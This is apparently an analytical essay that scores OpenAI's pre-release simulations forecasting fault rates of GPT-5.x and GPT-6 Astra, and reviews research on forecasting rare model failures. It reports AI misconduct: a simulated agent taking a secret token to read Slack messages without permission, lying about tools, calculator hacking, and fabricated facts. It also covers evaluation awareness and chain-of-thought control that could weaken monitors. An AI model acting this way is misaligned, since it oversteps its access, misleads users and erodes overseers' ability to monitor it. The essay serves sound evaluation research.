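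The choice matters far more when forecasts are judged by how close they come to the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that the simulation's forecast was closer than the previous rate for 8 of the 11 faults that changed by at least 1.5×. But the previous rate is off by at least 1.5× for all 11, because faults were included only if they had changed by that much. Any forecast that moves in the right direction will be closer unless it badly overshoots.

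A count of wins ignores how much closer the winning forecast was. For example, nobody would learn anything from a forecast that every fault will be 1% more common than it was with GPT-5.2. But seven of the 11 faults did become more common, so this rule would have beaten "no change" on those seven, one fewer than the simulation. Over all 20 faults, it would have won 13 times, while the simulation won 11.

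Grouping the faults by forecast gives a result less favourable to the simulation. Its forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least 1.5× for eight faults. It was closer to the outcome than "no change" for four of them (lying about tools, violent wrongdoing, needless requests for confirmation and mentions of an evaluation) and further away for the other four (harassment, fabricated facts, calculator hacking and claims of real-world experience). So when the simulation disagreed strongly with the old rate, a developer would have done about as well by choosing between them at random.

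OpenAI concentrates on large changes because they are the most important ones to get right before a release. Williams and colleagues also report results for the nine faults that changed by less than 1.5×, and the simulation beat the previous rate for only three of them. That selection is biased the other way, towards the previous rate, because it keeps only the cases in which "no change" was nearly right. None of the three registered hypotheses used the 1.5× threshold.

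### What a correlation of 0.91 measures

The correlation of 0.91 is weaker evidence that the simulation can forecast rates than it looks, because it pools faults of very different frequency. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, the rates run from 2.2 cases per 100,000 replies for mentions of an evaluation to 322.3 for fabricated facts. A forecaster who knows only which faults are always common and which are always rare will get a high correlation.

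Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrate the problem with an imaginary planet that has two small islands, one warm and one cold. The weather on each is unpredictable, and the forecasters have no skill because they draw their forecasts at random from the island's usual range of temperatures. But when an analyst pools the islands and scores the forecasts of temperatures above zero, standard measures show positive skill, because they count the difference between the two climates as forecasting skill. The bigger that difference is, the more skill they show. Hamill and Juras advise analysing each climate separately.

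Some faults are usually more common than others. To see how much of the correlation comes from these differences, one can score a forecast of "no change" the same way, since it uses only the usual frequencies. Meteorologists call this rule persistence, and CAWCR's *Forecast Verification* lists it among the usual reference forecasts for measuring skill. The paper doesn't list the rates for all 60 pairs, but it does list them for all 20 GPT-5.4 pairs.

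| GPT-5.4, all 20 faults | Simulation | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the real rates (log scale) | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Median error | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| Mean error | 2.6× | 2.0× |
| Forecasts within a factor of two | 15 | 13 |
| Largest error | 21× | 5× |

The simulation and the "no change" rule have practically the same correlation and median error. The simulation has a few more forecasts within a factor of two, but also by far the largest error, for calculator hacking. Without calculator hacking, the mean error would be 1.6× for the simulation and 2.0× for "no change". Correlation doesn't measure errors that all forecasts share. If every forecast had been ten times higher, the correlation on a log scale would still be 0.88.

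For the nine faults with data on all three releases, the simulation had a lower median error than "no change" only for GPT-5.1, the release with the largest changes. The simulation's median error for that release was 1.4×, compared with 1.8× for "no change". For GPT-5.2, the simulation's was 1.9× and that of "no change" was 1.3×. For GPT-5.4, they were 1.5× and 1.4× respectively.

A stricter check removes differences in how common each fault usually is. It divides each GPT-5.4 forecast and each outcome by GPT-5.2's real rate for that fault, then measures how well the forecast changes correlate with the real ones. "No change" gets no score on this test because it forecasts the same change, none, for every fault. The simulation's correlation is 0.39, which rises to 0.73 when one fault, calculator hacking, is left out.

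The 0.73 correlation is generous because it leaves out the worst miss, which was identified only after the fact. Both correlations may also be slightly too high, because the forecast and the outcome are both divided by GPT-5.2's measured rate. If that rate was high by chance for some fault, both would appear to fall. Still, this test gives a better idea than the 0.91 of what the simulation adds. It provided some real information about changes but made one very large error.

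### Why the old rates come so close

Williams and colleagues compared how much fault rates vary from week to week while a single model is in use with how much they change from one model to the next. They excluded weeks with unusually little data, and GPT-5.4, for which the data covered too short a period. For the typical fault, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next.

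A release is therefore only one of several things that affect a rate. Users ask for different things in December than in October, and OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Williams and colleagues warn that these prompt updates confound their comparison. Chance also affects the rate. GPT-5.2's sample has about 200,000 conversations over a little more than seven weeks. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a fault that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies would appear about three times a week, and that count could easily double or halve from one week to the next.

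This variation limits how accurate any pre-release forecast can be. If a rate can change by half within a few weeks without a new model, a forecast that is off by 1.5× may still be accurate about the model. The variation also favours the "no change" rule, which uses an average over the old model's whole period and so smooths out the weekly swings. The simulation draws its conversations from the same long period, but its own errors, such as the shortfall in harassment, offset part of this advantage.

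The pattern reverses for the faults that changed most. Above the 75th percentile, changes between models were larger than changes within one model's time in service. Ordinary fluctuations therefore have little to do with the release, but the largest changes seem to come with a new model, so a test of that model has a chance of catching them.

### What "no change" can never do

A developer deciding whether to release a model most wants to know whether some fault is about to become much more common. The previous-rate baseline always predicts that none is, much like the constant forecast of "no tornado" that outscored Sergeant Finley's forecasts.

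The simulation does much better when judged by its warnings. It forecast a rise of at least 1.5× in six of the 27 cases. All six rates rose, five of them by at least 1.5× and the sixth, graphic violence in GPT-5.1, by 1.47×. In total, eight rates rose by at least 1.5×. The simulation forecast rises that large for five of them, smaller rises for two, and no rise for the eighth, sexual content in GPT-5.2.

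Two of the six warnings concern extremism, and each of those depends on a single reply. The record is also worse across the full list of 20 faults for GPT-5.4, which includes misalignment. Seven faults rose by about 1.5× or more. The simulation forecast a rise from GPT-5.2's real rates for four of them, but a large rise only for lying about tools. It forecast a fall for calculator hacking, encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions.

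How useful this is depends on what the developer would do with it. One correct warning that the model will misreport its tools three times as often could justify a delay and a fix, and no rule based on old rates could have given that warning. But a wrong forecast of a fall can do harm. A developer who expected calculator hacking to stay at 11.0 cases per 100,000 would have kept watching for it, whereas one who believed the simulation's forecast of 1.7 might have stopped. A cautious developer could act on forecast rises but treat a forecast fall as "no change" until real traffic confirms it.

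### How far thirteen cases can go

The paper's chart of directional accuracy shows error bars of one standard error, calculated with the usual formula for a proportion. For 12 correct out of 13, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. Doubling it to get a 95% confidence interval gives a range from 78% to 107%, which goes above the maximum possible accuracy of 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain why. The formula depends on the central limit theorem, which holds that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. With few observations, or with a proportion near 0 or 1, the approximation fails and the intervals are usually too narrow. In their simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 observations. They recommend Bayesian intervals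 or the Wilson interval, which for a proportion *p* from *n* cases is

[p + z²/2n ± (z/2n) √(4np(1 − p) + z²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 12 out of 13, it runs from 67% to 99%. The more conservative Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution, runs from 64% to 99.8%. The Challenging Prompts' 7 out of 13 has a Wilson interval of 29% to 77%, so the two overlap. GPT-5.4's four correct directions out of four are compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from 51% to 100%.

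Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the 13 cases as independent. The cases come from only three releases and seven faults, and six of them involve extremism or hate. If a change in the simulation's software makes GPT-5.2 look better behaved than it is, it may do so for several faults at once. Bowyer and colleagues also tested groups of related questions and found that, with small samples, even a standard correction for grouping did not give correct intervals.

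Because both forecasters faced the same 13 cases, one could still be better even though their intervals overlap. A more direct comparison counts only the cases in which one was right and the other wrong. The simulation was right and the Challenging Prompts wrong in all five such cases. If each had been equally likely to be the right one, this would happen about 3% of the time. But three of the five were the extremism ties, and without them the simulation was right in two cases out of two, which would happen 25% of the time.

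The simulation was more accurate than "always up" in five cases and less accurate in one. If the two were equally accurate, a result at least this good would have an 11% chance of occurring. For ten cases to two, the chance would be about 2%. Three more releases with this many large changes would provide enough cases, provided OpenAI published the rates for each release and fixed the rules for choosing cases beforehand.

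## Forecasts printed in system cards

When a developer prints a forecast in a system card, readers get a dated number they can later compare with real use. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4, and its researchers then published the outcomes. It has since printed forecasts for GPT-5.5 (April 2026), GPT-5.6 (July) and GPT-6 Astra (September). The forecasting sections of the last two cards don't give the measured rates that readers would need to score the earlier forecasts.

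### GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT

In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI estimated that about 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 turns would break its harassment policy. It got this figure by replaying conversations with GPT-5.4.

The estimate does not account for the other safeguards that act on the model's replies. OpenAI expected those safeguards to make the real rate lower, so a lower rate in use could mean that the forecast was accurate or that it was much too high. Finding out which would require grading GPT-5.5's replies before the safeguards acted on them. OpenAI also warned of "significant biases" in some estimates, because its simulation of GPT-5.4 did not match GPT-5.4's real conversations. That warning is useful to a cautious reader, but it makes the forecast even harder to prove wrong.

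Harassment would also be a poor test of skill. Williams and colleagues had measured GPT-5.4's real harassment rate at 63.4 per 100,000, a figure they first saw two days before the GPT-5.5 card came out. The forecast of 56 is so close to that rate that the actual result could hardly show whether the simulation predicted better than assuming no change.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the company could not fairly validate its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed its simulation pipeline so much. OpenAI promised to make such checks a priority for future cards. Its harassment forecast fell by 85%, from 56 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Most of that fall must come from the new method, because OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it ran both models through the new pipeline.

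The old forecast is hard to check probably because OpenAI now selects, processes or grades conversations differently. A new simulator would not by itself prevent the check, since the forecast is only a number. OpenAI could have kept the forecast checkable by saving the April graders and filters and running them on a sample of GPT-5.5's real conversations.

### GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI mainly forecast changes from GPT-5.5. It simulated both models on conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the two simulated rates. Four changes passed its test for statistical significance:

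- Disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns.
- Disallowed replies about mental health would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%.
- Concealed uncertainty would fall by 10%.
- False claims about completed work would fall by about 30%.

OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of faults it tested. If it tested about 20, as in the GPT-5.4 study, chance alone could produce around two significant results, so some of the four may be noise.

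The GPT-5.6 card improves on its predecessor in one respect, by reporting how closely simulated rates match real ones. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5 and found a median error of 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misalignment. Most of the disallowed-content errors were small enough to be sampling noise, but several of the misalignment errors were not. The check tests only the simulation's fidelity, so it doesn't account for changes in what users ask.

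OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Measuring the actual rate in ChatGPT would have been a good test of the repairs made to the simulation since its forecast of this fault for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. But the safety and alignment sections of the Astra card include no ChatGPT outcomes for GPT-5.6 and no simulated ChatGPT forecast for Astra. Their forecasts cover only coding work inside OpenAI.

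### Simulating a coding agent

To replay a chat, a developer needs only the earlier messages. A coding agent also runs commands, edits files and queries other services, and its next step depends on what comes back. Giving an untested model the real tools would be risky, since deleting data is one of the behaviours that OpenAI wants to count. The company therefore has a second language model imitate the tools, as in its earlier Codex experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the procedure:

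1. OpenAI selects past Codex tasks from inside the company. It must be able to recover the conversation and the state of the files, and the agent must have used at least one tool.
2. It keeps everything before the agent's final turn. The new model then takes that turn, using the same software and system prompt as the real product.
3. Whenever the model calls a tool, the simulator writes a response. It can run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace to find out what would have happened.
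4. A monitor reads the turn, including the chain of thought, and assigns a type of misbehaviour and a severity from 0 to 4.
5. OpenAI repeats the process with the previous model on the same tasks and compares the two.

Severity 3 means a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. In one simulated task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking permission, Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has seen it only in false alarms and in artificial tests of the monitor.

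OpenAI scores realism as it did in that experiment, by how often a judge model mistakes the simulated continuation for the real one. The ideal score is again 50%.

| Model simulated | Judge | Judge picks the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.6% |

A judge that recognised the simulation in about 15% of pairs and guessed in the rest would produce Astra's figure. The judge also changed and may have become better at spotting fakes, so the lower scores for the newer models may not mean that the simulator got worse. The judge might also be responding to differences in style, since the real continuation often came from another model.

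Even a perfect average score would leave some doubt about severe behaviour, which occurs in roughly one task in a thousand, because the simulator could be realistic on ordinary file edits but unrealistic when an agent tries to enter a system it shouldn't use. If the simulator grants access that the real system would have refused, the agent may go on to do something it could not have done in practice.

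### The forecasts for internal coding work

OpenAI found severity-3 behaviour in 0.01% of GPT-5.5's simulated coding trajectories (records of an agent's reasoning and actions on a task), the same rate as for GPT-5.4. OpenAI forecast slightly more misbehaviour overall from GPT-5.5, nearly all of it minor.

OpenAI forecast more severity-3 actions for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, and it reports that monitoring of real internal use showed "increases of similar magnitude". This is the closest thing in the three cards to a confirmed forecast, and it is somewhat credible because the result was unfavourable to the new model. But OpenAI gives no figures for the monitored increase. Some of the conversations used in the simulation also came from internal use of a pre-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so people were already using a version of the model before OpenAI simulated it. OpenAI does not say whether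 it fixed the forecast before looking at the monitoring results. Without that information, the agreement is closer to a retrospective analysis than to an advance forecast.

For Astra, the simulation covered 54,218 tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns at severity 3, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 30% to 69%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Minor flags, at severity 1 or 2, fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, although Astra searched for credentials more often than its predecessor. OpenAI later ran the same comparison for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, on 50,319 tasks. The monitor flagged 42 of its turns at severity 3, compared with 66 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a reduction of 36% with a wider interval of 6% to 57%.

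The monitor may detect misalignment less reliably in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. It uses the chain of thought to identify misalignment, and OpenAI reports that Astra's chains are shorter and often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. This could explain the whole reduction only if the monitor missed more than half of the severe actions by Astra that it would have caught in GPT-5.6 Sol. That seems unlikely for deleted data or disabled safeguards, which are visible in the agent's actions, but more plausible for deception, where the chain of thought may be the only sign that a false statement was deliberate.

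If OpenAI uses the same monitor on real traffic, the monitor will miss the same kinds of behaviour there, so comparing the forecast with the outcome would not reveal the problem.

### When the model suspects a simulation

Astra's chain of thought showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of its simulated trajectories, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. The forecast depends on Astra behaving in the simulation as it would in deployment, where it should have much less reason to suspect a test. Suspicion could bias the forecast in either direction by making Astra more or less careful in the simulation.

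Astra voiced this awareness in about 5,200 trajectories. To account for the whole gap between the two models, suspicion of a test would have had to stop Astra from taking 39 severe actions in those trajectories. That is one in every 133 trajectories, about 12 times its average rate of severe actions, which could happen only if those tasks were also unusually likely to prompt such actions. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Awareness that the models put into words therefore probably does not explain the gap.

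Unspoken awareness is harder to rule out. In tests with reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control could leave any suspicion that it was being tested out of its chain of thought. However, the tests show only that Astra can control its chain of thought when told to, and OpenAI does not report that it did so in the simulation.

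OpenAI gives less weight to the 0.76% because several models produced the original traffic, and some may mention tests less readily than Astra does. It considers the judge's 42.6% more informative. Its objection to the comparison is fair, but the judge's score measures something different. The judge sees a real and a simulated continuation side by side, while Astra sees only one and can act on its suspicion halfway through a task. OpenAI also reports that metagaming, a related measure, was almost equally common in production and in the simulation, but it does not explain how this fits with the much larger gap in evaluation awareness.

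The simulation is still much harder to recognise than most purpose-built tests. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

The best check would use real tasks that Astra was given after its release inside OpenAI. Graders could count how often Astra mentioned a test in those tasks, then replay them in the simulator and count again. Because the model and tasks would be the same, any remaining gap between the two counts would come from the simulation.

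### Could a reader mark these forecasts?

The GPT-5.4 registration specified an outcome window, a scoring rule and a baseline. OpenAI gives none of these for the forecasts in the three later cards.

| Forecast | Traffic | Could a later reader mark it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5: harassment in 56 of 100,000 turns | ChatGPT, other safeguards off | No, because OpenAI no longer considers its measurements comparable |
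| GPT-5.5: severe behaviour in 0.01% of coding trajectories | Internal coding | No, because OpenAI has changed the severity levels |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: sexual content up 40% | ChatGPT, other safeguards off | Only with rates for both models from the same grader, before filtering |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: more severe coding behaviour than GPT-5.5 | Internal coding | The direction, if they trust OpenAI's summary, but not the size |
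| Astra: 53% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol | Internal coding | Only with real rates from the same monitor on comparable tasks |

The rate of severe misbehaviour reported in OpenAI's system cards rose from 0.01% for GPT-5.5 in April to 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol in September. Over that period OpenAI revised the grader's severity levels and increased the number of misbehaviour categories from 6 to 11, so readers can't tell how much of the rise came from the models and how much from the changes to the grader.

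The severity threshold is also a weakness, because a scorecard based on severity-3 flags could miss new kinds of misbehaviour. In April, OpenAI tested its monitor on real internal transcripts that people had labelled. The monitor gave the right severity to 97.6% of clear severity-3 cases, but only 69% of borderline ones reached that level. When OpenAI simulated a new kind of misbehaviour by removing the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, fewer than half of the severity-3 cases still scored that high.

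Safeguards further complicate the comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol runs with classifiers that, in certain sensitive domains, can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it, leaving no complete reply to grade. Inside OpenAI, monitoring of Astra can alert people who then stop its work. A fair comparison would have to count interrupted attempts as well as completed ones.

People may also give a more capable agent harder tasks and wider access, so Astra could be less prone to severe misbehaviour on any given task and still cause more of it in total. OpenAI designed the simulation to compare the models on identical tasks, so a rise in the real rate would not by itself prove the comparison wrong. The company calls these results an additional signal about internal risk and says they don't directly measure safety for outside customers.

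Sample size should not be a serious obstacle. The table shows roughly how many cases are needed from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a change as large as the forecast one, at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Forecast change | Rates | Cases needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| Minor coding flags, GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra | 19.46% → 13.62% | 630 tasks |
| Severe coding flags, GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra | 0.135% → 0.063% | 30,000 tasks |
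| Sexual content, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% → 0.07% | 235,000 replies |

The last figure is only slightly larger than the samples that Williams and colleagues collected for each of the older models. For coding, OpenAI already monitors all of Astra's internal work that involves tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of this monitoring, from probes of the model's internal activity to automated investigations and human responders. The company therefore already collects much of the data a scorecard would need.

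OpenAI has also begun to publish individual cases. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Such reports can reveal a fault that no forecast included, but checking a forecast rate also requires knowing how many tasks the company examined.

### Letting someone else do the marking

In Chan's proposed prediction evaluations, a developer predicts the results of tests it is not allowed to run, and a judge assesses the predictions. In his main example, a regulator is the judge and uses the predictions to help decide whether the developer may release a high-risk model. The regulator makes the tests more varied than the developer's own, and the developer makes its predictions in a monitored environment, using a detailed description of the tests. If the predictions are poor, the regulator could demand more testing,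 require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the developer's predictions improve.

Chan sees several obstacles. A developer has a strong incentive to run the forbidden tests in secret, but rules that withhold too much information could make even a well-understood model impossible to predict. Regulators may lack the staff and expertise to run the process. If nobody can predict test results well, or if all developers are about equally good at it, scoring each developer separately would reveal little.

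As a partial remedy for developers exaggerating dangers, Chan suggests that regulators grade the reasoning behind each prediction as well as the prediction itself, or look for developers who repeatedly overestimate. He leaves open whether penalties would lead companies to put more effort into understanding their models.

Forecasts of real use avoid the problem of secret test runs if the developer makes them before anyone uses the model, because the outcome does not exist yet. But Chan also warns that a developer that runs the second set of tests itself might alter the results to fit its predictions. This concern is more serious for forecasts of real use, because the developer owns the traffic and privacy rules limit who else may see it.

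An outside reviewer with access to the company's systems could reduce that risk. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week trial in which staff of Transluce, a research organisation, will work at OpenAI's offices. They will examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, and will report to the company and the public. If such a team also had access to real traffic, it could take one printed forecast, run the original grader on the tasks that followed and publish the predicted and observed figures.

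## Experiments that forecast rare failures from small samples

Deployment simulation can't measure failures that are too rare to appear in its sample, but these failures still happen in use. A model that fails on one prompt in a million and answers a million prompts a day will fail about once a day. Several research groups have tried to forecast such failures from small samples by measuring how close a model comes to failing.

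### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model answers *n* prompts without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the prompts are independent random draws, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 1,000 clean replies, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 failures in 100,000 uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean replies.

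This rule requires no theory of how failures arise, but it requires prompts that represent real use and a grader that catches every failure. It also discards useful information, because it counts a prompt that almost produced a bad reply the same as one that never would.

### From near misses to a forecast

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that information. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. A model's replies to the same prompt vary by chance, so a prompt that it normally refuses may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. Their method has four steps:

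1. Draw *m* prompts at random and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each, either by sampling many replies or by calculating the probability of one particular bad reply.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in *n* would exceed, where *n* is the number of prompts expected in use.

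The last step gives the forecast score Q(n), which converts back into a probability:

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

risk of the worst prompt = exp(−exp(−Q(n)))

The paper prints the first formula with ln n − b, which is a sign error because it doesn't follow from the line above.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns, and the line corresponds to the Gumbel pattern. Jones and colleagues expect this pattern by analogy with the scaling laws of AI training, in which a model's error falls predictably as training grows. They argue that drawing more prompts and keeping the riskiest is, like training, a kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but its fit still has to be tested against data.

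In an invented example, the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the tenth riskiest has a probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶). A line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. The exponent drops in size by a third, from 6 to 4, between the top 1% and the top 0.1% of prompts. If the line continues, it drops by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

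| Number of prompts | Exponent | Risk of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The worst of 100,000 prompts would therefore produce a bad reply about once in 60 attempts, although the test probably contained no bad replies. If the model answered each of the 100,000 prompts once, the line implies a 12% chance of at least one failure, whereas under the 3/n rule the test could not have ruled out 300 failures.

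The forecast depends heavily on the few riskiest prompts. If the riskiest prompt had an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 instead, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would drop from 1.7% to 0.03%. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the line steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are still sensitive to which prompts are in the test.

### What the 86% refers to

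In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether users could obtain dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts, and the team removed any containing a key word from the answer. They ran the test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. They usually defined the bad output as one fixed sentence per substance, because the probability of a fixed sentence can be calculated without sampling any replies.

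The team then divided the prompts into small evaluation sets and large "deployment" sets. The deployment sets therefore contained held-out prompts from the same generator and involved no real users.

Forecasts from 900 evaluation prompts to 90,000 deployment prompts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse cases. The "true risk" is the highest elicitation probability among the deployment prompts, not a count of failures. Forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time across all the sizes tested.

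The baseline was a *log-normal* forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores using their mean and standard deviation, then calculates the highest value to expect from that curve. The table converts the paper's average errors from a log scale to multiplicative errors.

| Quantity forecast | Fitted tail | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47× | 235× |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 6× | 4,500× |
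| Chance of at least one bad reply | 19× | 330× |

The fitted tail was clearly better on all three. It also underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

The 86% comes from a favourable setting. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, the average error was smaller for 90,000 deployment prompts than for any of the eight smaller deployment sizes, although the longest forecasts should be the hardest. Each substance had at most 100,000 prompts, so there could be only one forecast of that length per substance for each model, or at most 76 in total. Substances that lost too many prompts to the keyword filter would have dropped out, which may have left an easier set.

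A factor of ten also matters little when the risk is tiny. Many of the highest probabilities were far too small to matter in practice, and the paper's chart extends down to 10^−40. In absolute terms, the average errors of both methods were below two percentage points. The probabilities were so low partly because only one exact sentence counted, which excluded equally dangerous paraphrases.

### Comparison with simpler rules

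The log-normal baseline is weak because a bell curve fitted to typical prompts may describe extreme ones badly. A more informative baseline forecasts no change from the highest elicitation probability already seen in the evaluation. Jones and colleagues report this baseline for one experiment, in which they sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a key word. The fitted tail had an average error of about 1.5×, compared with 3× for the no-change forecast, which is a skill of 0.64 on the log scale. Any sensible upward adjustment would have gained some of this advantage, since the riskiest prompt in a larger set is usually riskier than the riskiest in a small one.

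In the same experiment, the highest probability was sometimes below 50% in the evaluation but above 50% in deployment. The fitted tail correctly forecast a value above 50% in 75% of these cases. But the cases were selected by their outcome, so always forecasting a value above 50% would have scored 100%. Without the number of false alarms, the 75% is little guide to how useful the warnings would be.

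Another experiment tested whether the forecasts could help the team choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attack prompts on a fixed budget. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time, but that group is again selected by outcome.

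The method also worked on less hostile prompts. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. On single questions, the average error was 1.14× for the fitted tail and 1.32× for the log-normal baseline. When they combined the answers to groups of ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate. The team notes that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from its behaviour in open-ended use.

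### What the fitted line assumes

The fitted tail gives a much more precise answer than the 3/n rule, but it needs stronger assumptions. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two: the tail must remain nearly straight up to deployment size, and the evaluation must include the kinds of prompt that cause the worst results in deployment.

The second assumption can fail even if both sets are random samples of the same traffic. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that nearly always works. A test of 900 prompts has only a 9% chance of including such a prompt, while 90,000 prompts would contain about nine. Without one, the line would reflect only the other prompts. The 3/n rule would still be correct, since a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is well below its limit of 1 in 300.

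Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts from WildChat marked as toxic. They measured risk as the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven open models they tested. In one example, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and forecast the highest risk among another 2,050. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the second set was only about eight times as large. They chose that example to illustrate a large error, so it is weaker evidence than the underestimates across all eleven models.

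Their analysis also suggests why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were, by contrast, usually too high. Random variation among the top ten scores tends to make the forecast too high, while kinds of prompt missing from the sample make it too low. Prompts that one model wrote from one set of instructions are probably more alike than those of real users, so fewer kinds would be missing. If so, the original experiment was an easy test of the assumption that matters most in real use.

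As a remedy, Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to make its tail easier to forecast. On the toxic WildChat prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model trained this way might lower its risk scores without becoming safer, for example by moving the bad content later in its reply.

The choice of risk score can also make the fitted line unreliable. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) examines replies scored by Detoxify, a toxicity classifier whose scores cannot exceed 1. The classifier gave very different toxic replies almost the same score, just below 1, so the shape of the fitted tail reflected the classifier's upper limit rather than the model's behaviour.

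### Measuring the risk of a single prompt

Jones and colleagues mostly relied on fixed sentences because sampling enough replies to measure a small elicitation probability takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, offer a way to measure it with less compute. They first showed that checking a single reply to each request can miss harmful behaviour. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards). When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, the reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 varied replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them.

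Their method is *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the model by weakening its internal tendency to refuse, sample *k* replies from it, and correct for the change:

estimated risk = (1/k) × the sum, over harmful replies, of (probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe model)

If the unsafe model gives a certain harmful reply once in 100 attempts and the real model would give it once in a million, that reply counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The baseline was ordinary sampling from the real model, and the team treated estimates from 10,000 such samples as the truth. Importance sampling matched these estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a developer could use it but most outside testers of closed models could not.

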